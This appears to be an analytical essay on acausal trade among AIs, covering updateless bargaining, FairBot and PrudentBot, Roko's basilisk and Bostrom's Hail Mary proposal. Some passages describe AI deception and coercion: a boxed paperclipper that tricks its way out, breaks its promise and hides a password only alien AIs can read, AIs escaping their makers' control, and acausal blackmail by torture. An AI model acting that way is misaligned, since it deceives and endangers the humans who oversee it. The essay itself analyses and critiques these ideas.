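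In a symmetric version, Omega asks a person for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives them $10,000 if they would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases end up $9,900 richer, and people who would refuse in both get nothing. This is close to a trade between two possible worlds, except that the same person is on both sides and Omega supplies the money.

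### Sharing every world

*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* has a different agent for each outcome of a coin toss. Alice, a computer scientist, has two AIs ready to run. One shares human values and the other is a paperclip maximiser, but they make decisions in exactly the same way. Alice tosses a coin to choose between them and starts the friendly one. Years later, it learns about the coin toss and the AI that Alice never started. The problem is whether it should make some paperclips.

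An evidential agent would not trade, because it already knows there is no paperclipper whose behavior its choice could be evidence about. An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before the coin toss. If each AI gives the other's goal a share of whatever world it wins, both goals get something however the coin lands. Since the AIs can predict each other, they don't need a separate predictor like Omega.

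In comments on LessWrong in 2009, Nesov applied the idea to the actual future, giving Nelson part of the credit. A paperclipper might wipe out humanity and then, after thinking harder about its own decision-making, notice that people could have built a friendly AI instead. It would then set aside some of its resources for human values and restore humanity from whatever information was left. In return, friendly AIs would make paperclips in the worlds where they won. Nesov thought humanity's share should depend on how likely people had been to build a friendly AI, so efforts to build one would be worth something even in worlds where they failed.

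Suppose that each AI wins in half of the possible worlds. The paperclipper's utility is simply its share of a world. The friendly AI's utility is the square root of its share, so the first few per cent matter far more to it than the last few. Without trade, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Now suppose the friendly AI gives up 2% of each world it wins and receives 1% of each world the paperclipper wins:

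- The friendly AI gets √0.98, or about 0.99, in half of the worlds and √0.01, or 0.1, in the other half. Its expected utility is about 0.545.
- The paperclipper gets 0.99 in half of the worlds and 0.02 in the other half. Its expected utility is 0.505.

Both gain, but they could gain much more. Because of its diminishing returns, the friendly AI does best with a steady share of every world. Any equal share between 25% and 50% leaves both sides better off than they would be without trade:

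| Friendly AI's share where it wins | Its share where the paperclipper wins | Friendly AI's expected utility | Paperclipper's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 1% | 0.545 | 0.505 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.707 | 0.5 |

At 25% the paperclipper takes the whole gain, and at 50% the friendly AI does. They have to settle on the same figure without talking. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, would give the friendly AI about 37%, but updateless decision theory doesn't require either of them to use it.

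If the friendly AI's utility were also linear, there would be nothing to bargain over. Each extra per cent that the friendly AI received in one half of the worlds would be worth exactly as much to it as a per cent it gave up in the other half, and the same would be true of the paperclipper. One side could gain only what the other lost. (Two linear agents can still trade if each world happens to suit the other's product, like the metal and wood in the earlier example of paperclips and stamps.)

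People disagree about whether human values have such diminishing returns. Soares has guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two half-sized ones, because people can have more fun together than apart. A commenter thought this was astronomically wrong, and would prefer a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including loved ones, to a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. Earlier, a LessWrong participant had suggested that a friendly AI should want as many resources as it could get even if people's needs were modest, since it could trade the surplus for resources in other worlds.

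The terms also depend on each AI's chance of winning. If the friendly AI wins only 1% of the worlds, it can get at most about 1% of every world. That would still raise its expected utility from 0.01 to nearly 0.1, but it would have to give up about 99% of each world it won. Someone choosing before the outcome was known might be delighted with this bargain, but people living in a world the friendly AI had won might not be.

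One odd conclusion of the early discussions was that a world ruled by a paperclipper is better than a world with no AI at all, because the paperclipper can trade with friendly AIs that might have existed. Nobody took this as a reason to build a paperclipper, since any reduction in the chance of a friendly AI would far outweigh the gains from trade.

Other participants doubted that human values would get a noticeable share. An AI might have any of countless goals, and human values are especially complicated, so a paperclipper dividing its favours among all possible goals might give humanity almost nothing. Nesov answered that a goal's weight depends on how likely somebody was to build an AI with that goal. Most conceivable goals are excluded because the paperclipper cares only about bearers of other goals who are able and willing to help it. One early defender of the idea later stopped believing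 that such trade was probably feasible, but still thought it possible in theory.

### Predictors that predict each other

Each AI in these trades has to predict an AI that is also predicting it. If A simulates B, the simulated B simulates A, which simulates B again, and so neither AI ever finishes.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) showed how computer programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Earlier writers had shown that a program can cooperate without being exploited if it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But this program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, defects even against a copy with one irrelevant comment added to the code.

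Their alternative, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is much harder to see what happens when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one might expect both to find nothing and defect. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

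1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. This follows from FairBot's code, so Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever Peano arithmetic can prove a statement of that form, it can also prove P itself.
4. So P has a proof. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

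Löb's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. Step 3 looks like cheating because it seems that any sensible system should accept this implication for every P. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the reasoning behind the theorem in words. Logicians can construct a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate". Suppose it has a proof. The programs can then prove that it has one and combine the two into a proof of cooperation, which makes them cooperate. This reasoning establishes what the sentence claims, so it is a proof of the sentence, and the programs do cooperate. The sentence's single reference to itself replaces the endless chain of A predicting B predicting A.

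The two FairBots can be different programs, written in different programming languages and even relying on different axioms. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of A makes B true, and a proof of B makes A true. A proof of both therefore makes both true, so Löb's theorem again implies that both programs cooperate.

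FairBot has one expensive habit, which is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but showing this takes slightly stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To be sure that there is no such proof, one has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself. PrudentBot adds that assumption for its second test, and without it could not even cooperate with itself. If mutual cooperation pays each side 2, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting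 against a cooperator pays 3, the two programs score as follows:

| Opponent | FairBot's score | PrudentBot's score |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against a program that always cooperates by comparing it to going out with a cold. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital but didn't, and nobody thinks the host therefore owes it a chance to infect other people. They also prove that any program of this general type that provably cooperates with FairBot must cooperate with CooperateBot too, unless it uses some test involving a third party and not just how its opponent treats it. PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, however, because for any program there is a conceivable opponent that punishes what it does.

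These programs search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run them. In 2016 Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, removed this limitation in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch's FairBot checks only proofs of up to *k* characters, and two such programs still cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to guess the result, and none gave the right answer for a valid reason.

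Critch and colleagues later renamed the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compared it with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. For large *k*, two CUPODs prove that they will defect and then do so, because Löb's theorem works in reverse for them, even though CUPOD seems nicer because it cooperates by default. Programs can also cooperate through proofs without being certain of each other. If each program cooperates with probability *q* on proving that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 90% of the time when *q* is 0.95.

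Critch and colleagues guessed that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it for a particular proof system and checked the result with the proof assistant Lean. Their system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image, such as DUPOC and CUPOD, must therefore do opposite things when they meet. No program can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC must be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues left open whether all the programs in the 2014 paper, including PrudentBot, have versions that a real computer could run.

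Barasz and colleagues say these results do not yet mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because their programs read each other's code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations. Critch and colleagues reply that the computation can take a fraction of a second if the first proof a program tries is the right one. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and the models produced some cooperative programs and some deceptive ones.

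The lack of source code remains the more serious problem for trade between possible worlds. Alice's AI could read the file that Alice never ran, but a paperclipper that destroyed humanity would have no such file for a friendly AI that nobody finished. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what its opponent observes, the players can do no better than in the ordinary game, in which both defect. Similarly, if a friendly AI would reach the same conclusion about an honest paperclipper as about a cheating one, the paperclipper has no reason to be honest. FairBot also doesn't settle whether a share should be 25% or 50%. Barasz and colleagues found that in games with more than two options, programs like it only turn the original game into a bargaining problem.

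### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai took Nesov's suggestion further in the 2009 discussion, reasoning that if AIs can trade across possible worlds, then perhaps every sufficiently intelligent agent in every world should adopt the same compromise between all their preferences. Nesov thought that nobody would need to change their preferences, because a group of agents that cooperates perfectly already acts like a single agent.

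The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, popularised the idea of such mergers under the name "values handshakes". In his example, humans build an AI that wants paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. The two meet and agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the universe, but they might do better to replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI could use each resource for whichever product the resource suits best, and would present a united front to any third party.

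Alexander then removes the need for the superintelligences to meet. A superintelligence could estimate which others exist across all possible universes and what they would agree to, and adopt the average of their values. Weak members might get little say in such a pact, but each member might have turned out weak itself, so, as in counterfactual mugging, it might favour giving the weak more weight. The members would then maximise the total utility of everybody in the pact, which Alexander identifies with the moral law. The essay, which appeared on April Fools' Day, ends by deriving something very much like God.

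The weak step is the claim that joining the pact is always better, even for a purely selfish AI. Whether joining is better depends on the exchange rate between different values. Suppose the friendly AI and the paperclipper from the square-root example merge into an AI that adds their two utilities. It would devote 25% of every world to human values, the share at which the friendly AI gains nothing by joining. The friendly AI would have to insist on a different formula, and averaging everyone's values does not provide one.

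### Why a paperclipper might keep everything

In 2022, Soares argued that decision theory would not make a paperclipper generous. Soares pointed out that agents that follow logical decision theories cooperate only when the other side's behaviour depends on theirs, not because they like cooperating. In Newcomb's problem, for example, they take both boxes if the predictor fills the opaque box whatever she predicts.

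Suppose people have a paperclipper locked in a computer and will release it if it promises them half the universe. Soares expects it to trick its way out, but sets that aside. The people examine it, decide there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, and release it, because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than whatever the next AI would give them. They can't tell whether it will cheat, so they would have released it either way. The paperclipper would gain nothing by giving up half the universe, so it cheats. In the terms of the 2014 paper, it is PrudentBot and the people are CooperateBot.

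The paperclipper might gain by being easy to understand, but it would gain even more by only seeming that way. Soares imagines it hiding a password in a part of its mind that humans can't understand but an alien superintelligence can. It could then cooperate with anyone who can read the password, while cheating everyone else. People who understood its mind well enough to rule this out could probably build a friendly AI, so they would have no need to bargain.

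This is a strong argument against deals between a superintelligence and present-day humans, but Nesov's bargain is with a friendly superintelligence, which might be much better at telling an honest paperclipper from a cheat. Soares also objected to that version, arguing that a friendly AI that wants another half-universe of good things can get it by keeping the half it would have traded away. It would also have to work out which AIs to compensate, as in Matolcsi's plan. Soares allowed that friendly AIs might devote a few stars to a mixture of likely goals in return for an asteroid's worth of survivors in many worlds, but thought the trade looked dicey.

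The first of these objections assumes that human values are roughly linear. If the square-root example is closer to the truth, gaining the second half of one world is worth much less than gaining the first half of another. Several critics also thought Soares had set too high a threshold by arguing about half the universe. One of them suggested that an AI might well use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources for the people alive when it took over, which could be enough for those who survived the takeover.

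### Norms instead of deals

By 2023, Critch had come to think that the usual stories about acausal trade, in which two civilisations simulate each other and strike a private deal, focus on the wrong thing. He argued that written arguments about each other would take far fewer resources than simulations, because Löb's theorem and similar results let such arguments end without a regress. He also argued that producing what many distant civilisations value would be more efficient than finding a partner who wants something unusual, and that civilisations could go beyond trade and reason their way to shared rules, including rules about which trades to refuse.

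Critch called the result "acausal normalcy", since the rules might be familiar. The main candidate was respect for boundaries, such as skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Under this rule, aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. Critch thought moral philosophers had long reasoned in roughly this way. He did not expect AIs to discover and obey such rules automatically, so he did not see the rules as a solution to the dangers of AI.

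One commenter asked why civilisations would settle on rules when they could merge their values, and added that most of the participants might be AIs that had escaped their makers' control. Critch replied that merging leaves an agent vulnerable, because the parties have to choose a formula for combining their values, and one of them might first rewrite itself to have wildly exaggerated preferences so that the formula favours it. He argued that they would need some rules about boundaries before they could safely merge.

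Another reader agreed that abstract reasoning was more plausible than simulation but doubted that the rules would look so human. For example, most civilisations might have some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, and so have a rule against them that nobody on Earth has thought of. This seems to me the more serious difficulty. Critch's examples show that rules about boundaries are easy to state and agree on, but not that a paperclipper with nothing to fear from humans would gain by following them.

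### Choosing a prior

An updateless AI also has to decide how far back to go when it judges a policy. As a reader of Nesov's puzzle pointed out, if people judge a policy by what they knew before learning whether they would meet Omega or No-mega, they are relying on probabilities they now know to be out of date. If they judge it by what they know after meeting Omega and seeing the coin, paying only loses them $100.

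The same choice can determine whether a trade happens. Suppose the paperclipper judges policies from a prior on which people had only a 1% chance of building a friendly AI. In the exchange of 2% for 1%, it would then lose 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 in expected utility and gain 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so it will refuse, even if the friendly AI's prior gives each of them an even chance. It could also use a prior from an earlier time, as one of Nesov's critics suggested, when humanity might never have evolved. Soares's point that a 20% chance of survival need not mean survival in 20% of quantum branches raises a similar problem. An AI that judges from an early state of ignorance would count all the worlds that seemed possible then, whereas one that counts only real branches might find hardly any in which people survived.

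Nesov gave a version of the problem in which the two possible worlds depend on a digit of pi instead of a coin flip. Suppose Alice starts the friendly AI if the millionth digit is even and the paperclipper if it is odd. If the AIs calculate the digit before choosing a policy, they know that one of the two worlds was never possible, so the AI in that world has nothing to offer and the other keeps everything. If they choose before calculating, they have the same reason to share as they would with a coin. But it is hard to say what an AI should believe about arithmetic it has not yet done.

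One reader of Soares's argument put their hope in a version of updateless decision theory in which an AI judges policies as if it did not yet know which agent it was or what it wanted. A paperclipper reasoning this way would give human values some weight because it might have had them. Another reader objected that a paperclipper would already know its own goal by the time it could adopt such a rule, so it would have no reason to do so. An AI may instead prefer whichever prior gives its own goal the strongest bargaining position, and may rush to commit to that prior before working out what other AIs have chosen.

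## Roko's argument about a punishing benevolent AI

In Nelson's plan and in the bargains between possible worlds, the danger comes from AIs with the wrong goals. In July 2010 the LessWrong contributor Roko argued that an AI with the right goals might also be dangerous, because acausal reasoning could lead it to punish people who had tried to bring it about. Hearing the argument was itself supposed to put people at risk, so it became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The argument fails at several steps, though some of the usual refutations are better than others.

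### The post

On 22 July, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, Roko had complained that markets pay people for being useful to others, while nothing similar rewards people who give to the most effective charities. Giving could even cost donors their relationships, and some supporters of the Singularity Institute had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. The next day Roko published a second post, about a future AI that might supply the missing incentive in a horrible way. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

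1. A singleton that carries out CEV would want to have been built sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day without it, and humanity might destroy itself before anyone builds it.
2. It could have a policy of punishing people who knew about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it.
3. People who foresaw this policy would give more, to escape punishment.
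4. The extra money would make a good outcome more likely and bring it forward.
5. An AI that reasons acausally chooses its policies partly for the effect of people predicting them, so it might adopt this one.

Only people who could foresee the AI's punishment policy would be in danger, because punishing anyone else could not have changed how much they gave. Roko imagined a future of plenty for people who had ignored existential risk, and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked to reduce it. Giving more out of fear would not be safe, since it would show the AI that the threat worked.

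Roko proposed a way out, the "quantum billionaire trick" of the post's title. On the many-worlds interpretation, someone who bets on a quantum event wins in some branch, so a person who bought a lottery ticket and firmly committed to donating any winnings would give away a fortune in that branch. Roko thought this might count as keeping their side of the bargain. The trick seems inadequate, because a fair $1 bet with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million raises average giving across the branches by exactly $1. An AI that weighted branches in the usual way would have little reason to be satisfied. When a commenter asked whether Roko was actually doing all this, Roko answered "sure".

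### An objection to CEV

According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 LessWrong post, Roko wanted the Singularity Institute to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people who work to reduce existential risk). Roko was not asking for donations. When a commenter remarked that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than another donation, Roko sided with the mob.

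Popular accounts usually present Roko's argument as a reason to help create the AI rather than as a criticism of CEV. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes a choice between helping to create an all-powerful AI and risking eternal punishment. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, opens its article *Roko's basilisk* by comparing the argument to Pascal's wager and describing it as a reason to support certain ideas about AI financially, but later acknowledges that Roko was pointing out a possible flaw in CEV.

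The 2015 post traces the confusion to a mistake in logic. Roko claimed that *if* people built an AI with CEV, it would punish those who had given too little. Someone who accepts that claim could conclude either that everyone should give more or, as Roko did, that nobody should build the AI. The post also notes that accounts describing the argument as a fundraising device never cite anyone who used it that way.

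Roko's preference for the mob also counts against the third premise. He foresaw the policy and responded by opposing the AI that would adopt it. If enough people did the same, the policy would delay the AI's arrival instead of hastening it.

### What the AI would gain by punishing

Once the AI exists, punishing ungenerous donors would use up resources without increasing what they gave or making the AI arrive sooner. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore not punish them, and neither would one that follows evidential decision theory and already knows what everyone gave.

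Many LessWrong users made this objection, and it holds for most AIs. But an updateless agent might carry out a pointless punishment for the same reason that it pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's reference article *Roko's basilisk* illustrates this with two agents. Alice lives first and has an exact copy of the source code of Bob, who does not exist yet. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can see from his code that he won't bother to punish her. If he follows a logical decision theory, he can reason that his decision to punish also determines what she predicts.

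The policy's value, judged in advance, depends on four quantities. Let *b* be what the AI gains, by its own values, when one more person gives everything, and let *c* be what it loses by punishing one person. Let *g*₁ be the chance that someone gives everything if the AI really will punish, and *g*₀ the chance if it won't. The policy is worth having only if

(*g*₁ − *g*₀) × *b* > (1 − *g*₁) × *c*.

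Suppose that Alice, who can read the code, has a 30% chance of giving everything to an AI that will punish and a 1% chance of giving everything to one that won't. The policy is then worthwhile if *b* is more than about 2.4 times *c*. But someone who has only read about the AI on a forum might be frightened enough to have a 30% chance of giving everything whether or not the AI would follow through. The left side of the inequality is then zero, because following through wouldn't make that person any more likely to give, and punishing the people who held out would be a pure loss.

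### Whether people could foresee the policy

Roko's argument fails mainly because real people cannot tell whether the AI would carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky made this point on Reddit in 2014. An AI with any influence over the past would prefer that people believe in the punishment while it avoided using resources to carry it out, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would prefer to be trusted and then defect. People would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had enough of this knowledge to become a target for blackmail, even if they were trying to.

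FairBot gets this kind of knowledge by reading its opponent's code, and two AIs that badly wanted to cooperate might work hard to understand each other. People have no such reason to study a blackmailer, since understanding it better would only give it a motive to carry out its threats.

A later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, tries to rescue the argument. It concedes that Roko's original AI is unlikely to exist and that the consensus on LessWrong is against acausal extortion of humans, so it drops CEV and considers any AI whose goal makes it want to exist in as many worlds as possible. It cites the many readers who remain disturbed after hearing the refutations as evidence that the threat can affect people. But this only shows that people are frightened, and the AI benefits from their fear whether or not it punishes anyone. The argument needs evidence that people would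 be less frightened of an AI that was bluffing.

The same post replies to the objection about wasted resources by suggesting that the AI could punish people only in a small, randomly chosen fraction of worlds. This would use fewer resources, but it would also make the threat even harder to tell apart from a bluff, because people would have to distinguish an AI that punishes in one world in a million from one that never does.

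Roko's second premise is harder to defend if the donors die before the AI arrives. The AI would then have to punish simulated copies of them, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that most of the information needed to reconstruct a dead person would be permanently lost. The donors would also have to care what happened to a copy. These objections don't apply to people still alive when the AI arrives. The novelist Charles Stross objected more broadly that if an AI develops by repeatedly improving an early program, present-day people have only a very indirect influence on when it appears, so *b* in the inequality is small.

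### AIs with opposite demands

In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy. If one AI punishes people for giving too little and another punishes them for giving at all, a donor can't escape both. This is the standard reply to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should worship God because the possible reward is infinite. The reply is that a different god might punish people who worshipped out of calculation. By 2020 Roko had accepted that the basilisk has the same "many gods" problem.

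The opposing threats do not have to cancel exactly. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the wager is a poor comparison, because the AI might arise on this planet within decades and people could affect whether it does. The post also doubts that rival AIs would leave humans facing contradictory threats, since agents that can bargain acausally should be able to coordinate.

The first point is fair. Not knowing which of two possibilities is likelier doesn't make them equally likely, and in 2010 people were trying to build an AI with CEV, while nobody was trying to build one that punished its supporters. The many-gods reply is therefore weaker against Roko's own AI than against the vaguer AIs of later versions. Still, someone who gives away everything they have is certain to lose it, and to justify that loss the argument would have to show which threat is more probable and by how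 much. The appeal to coordination doesn't show this. AIs competing to be the one humanity builds would each want people to help them and not their rivals, and even if they reached an agreement, nobody today could say what it would require of a donor.

Roko also considers that friendly superintelligences elsewhere might retaliate against an AI that tortured people. If the AI expected to lose a millionth of its resources this way, torture would have to increase the share of worlds in which the AI existed by at least as much to be worthwhile. Roko thinks such an increase is plausible but doesn't estimate it.

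### Whether humanity would endorse it

For an AI with CEV, the cost *c* includes how bad the punishment is by human standards. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust but called it the sort of injustice a utilitarian would commit, since it might save many more people than it hurt. The argument therefore treats CEV as a form of utilitarianism, but CEV instead follows people's extrapolated wishes. It also requires less agreement to block an action than to take one, so a large minority firmly opposed to torturing donors might be enough to block the punishment.

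Yudkowsky said the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped create it was about zero, and that if a design were going to do this, he would build a different one. It is hard to disagree with his rejection of torture. Many people object even to an imaginary utopia that depends on one child's suffering, as in Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*.

Milder penalties are less clear-cut, because people already accept fines and prison sentences as deterrents. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might conceivably allow an AI to give a slightly smaller share of the future to people who knew about the danger and did nothing. But lawmakers announce fines in advance and people can see whether courts impose them, whereas Roko's donors would have to guess both the rule and the penalty. A well-meaning AI could also reward people who helped, as one reader of LessWrong's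 article suggested. This would encourage donations without hurting anyone, although people already living in a utopia might not value an extra reward very much.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky responded to the post on 24 July by calling Roko an idiot and telling readers not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive. He then deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from LessWrong until October 2015. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said that the post had harmed some readers. The ban led outsiders to think that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and it hid the comments refuting the argument from people who were worried. In 2014 Yudkowsky explained that he had never thought Roko was right about CEV. He had been angry that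 Roko published the idea despite believing it would endanger readers, and he feared that some unknown variant might really be dangerous. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake". According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, other users generally rejected the argument at the time and became more sceptical later, though RationalWiki describes some early commenters who feared that reading the post had put them in danger. In a 2016 survey of self-selected current and former LessWrong users, 79% of the 1,606 people who answered the question said they had never felt anxious about the basilisk. Another 12% said they had, but only because they worried about everything, and 9% simply said yes.

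### Harm from a well-meaning goal

Roko's example doesn't work, but it raised the broader question of whether a well-meaning goal combined with acausal reasoning can justify harm. In principle it can, even without CEV or donors. An AI that simply adds up benefits and harms will punish whenever the left side of the inequality is larger, and that side may be large if the people it threatens can read its code. Updateless reasoning can also justify harms that no longer help anybody by the time they happen.

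Roko's solution was to rule out negative incentives, at least against people working to reduce existential risk. A rule against using them on anyone would also forbid Nelson's plan. In his angry comment, Yudkowsky advised people to ignore all such blackmail. He also proposed that if a distant superintelligence ever did blackmail people successfully, a friendly AI could cancel out the effects of whatever they had done under the threat, so that the blackmailer would gain nothing.

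## Bostrom's plan to let distant AIs influence ours

Roko wanted to replace CEV because of what it might do to its own supporters. Bostrom had the more practical worry that nobody would know how to program it in time. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) compares CEV with the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Programmers could probably give an AI the pi goal, but the result would be dangerous. CEV might turn out very well, but in 2014 it was far beyond anyone's ability to code. Bostrom looked for a goal simple enough to program that also had some chance of an acceptable outcome.

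Bostrom proposed making the AI follow the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere, hoping that some of them have values close to human ones. He called this the Hail Mary approach, after the long, desperate pass in American football. In a forum discussion of *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, one reader found the name confusing because such a pass rarely succeeds, while the plan aims at a good chance of a small win.

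### Copying, asking and looking for beacons

Bostrom had already described a form of the plan in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 21*, a 2015 reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, groups it with other "value learning" proposals, in which designers tell an AI where to find its values and let it work out what they are. A reader of the guide suggested that Bostrom would have the AI look to alien AIs rather than alien civilisations because a powerful AI can probably state its goals precisely, whereas a civilisation contains many people who disagree.

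In the original version, Earth's AI would copy the physical structures that it believes alien superintelligences build. It couldn't see these structures, so it would need some measure of how close its copy is likely to be. Humans would judge a large person to be more like a small person than like a cylinder of the large person's size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rate the cylinder as more similar. Programmers would also have to express space, time and matter in code.

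In a second version, which avoids copying, the AI imagines an alien superintelligence seeing a message that describes the AI's situation and asks for a program to run. Nobody sends the message; the AI works out which program the alien would have supplied and runs it. The alien may be much better than humans at encoding values, and might supply a program for its own makers' CEV, but it might equally supply one that serves only itself. Designers would need a way to pick out superintelligent agents in a world model the AI has not yet formed, a way to question them, and a definition of what they would have said in a situation that never happened. Bostrom also suggested consulting many aliens and letting the AIs they specify negotiate a joint program while securely confined.

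In the third version, the AI looks for "beacons" that alien AIs have actually created for AIs like it to find. This removes the need for hypothetical questions, but the aliens would know little about who was looking. They probably couldn't help particular people on Earth, and they might waste enormous resources trying to build the most influential beacon.

The reading group raised two further problems. If every civilisation used the Hail Mary approach, every AI would look to the others for values and none would have any to pass on. An AI might also predict an alien AI's values most accurately by simulating the minds of the civilisation that built it, and those minds could suffer. The commenter who raised the second problem preferred to aim the AI at a hypothetical humanity that had taken AI safety more seriously and waited a few hundred years before building an AI.

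### Paying in cookies

Bostrom's new version in December 2014 used acausal trade. Designers would give the AI a "porous" value, one that covers a huge volume of space but takes very few resources to satisfy in any one place. His example is a desire for at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about as big as the observable universe. A cookie might be a particular one-megabyte file. Earth's AI can make the cookie in its own Hubble volume, but it needs other AIs to make the rest. They can do so with very few resources, and in return Earth's AI lets them influence how it uses its own.

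Soares later objected that, under Matolcsi's plan, survivors elsewhere would have to guess which AI to compensate. Cookies ease that difficulty because designers can give their AI a goal that is easy to guess. Bostrom saw another advantage in having the help delivered locally. A kind alien AI knows nothing about the individuals living on Earth, but it can use its influence to have Earth's AI look after them. He also thought that giving other civilisations' AIs some influence might be decent in itself, and might make those civilisations more likely to do the same.

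Bostrom listed five requirements for a cookie recipe:

- A superintelligence can make the cookie cheaply. Otherwise the trade wastes resources on an object that nobody values for itself.
- Human programmers can specify it.
- Another civilisation at the human level would struggle to discover it, since such a civilisation could make cookies without being able to offer anything useful in return.
- Another superintelligence can discover it easily.
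- It rarely appears as a side effect of other projects, or at least a superintelligence can easily avoid making it.

A data file suits these requirements because a program can recognise one without assuming anything about what the physical world is made of. The third and fourth requirements can both be met, though they seem to conflict, because an alien AI doesn't have to get the recipe right first time. If each file cost no more than a floppy disk, the AI could make a septillion (10²⁴) different ones, which a human-level civilisation could not do. Bostrom therefore wanted a fairly obscure Schelling point, an option that separate parties each pick because they expect the others to pick it.

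### What a cookie is worth

The porous value can be a small addition to another goal. Let *U*₁ be the AI's score on its main goal, such as the designers' best attempt at CEV. Let *U*₂ be its cookie score, between 0 and 1, which might be the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. When *U*₁ is zero or more, Bostrom defines the AI's overall utility, *U*, as

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂.

The non-negative weight γ determines how much the cookies matter compared with the main goal. The last term includes a tiny number, ε, so that the AI still values cookies even if *U*₁ is exactly zero.

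Multiplying the two scores matters because *U*₁ may have no upper limit. An AI that counts its paperclips in trillions would ignore a cookie score that added at most 1 to the total. With multiplication and a γ of 0.1, cookies everywhere make whatever the AI achieves worth 10% more.

If *U*₁ is negative, the same formula would make cookies lower the AI's utility. At *U*₁ = −100, cookies everywhere would bring it to about −110. Bostrom therefore uses *U*₁(1 + γ − γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂ for negative *U*₁, which gives −110 with no cookies and about −100 with cookies everywhere.

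The cookies mainly protect against a mistake in *U*₁. Suppose the designers aim for CEV and accidentally produce a paperclip maximiser that values only the paperclips it makes itself and dismisses the possibility that it is in a simulation. Neither anthropic capture nor a bargain between possible worlds would influence this AI. But if its utility function also includes the cookie term, it still has a reason to please alien AIs, some of which might want it to be kind to humans.

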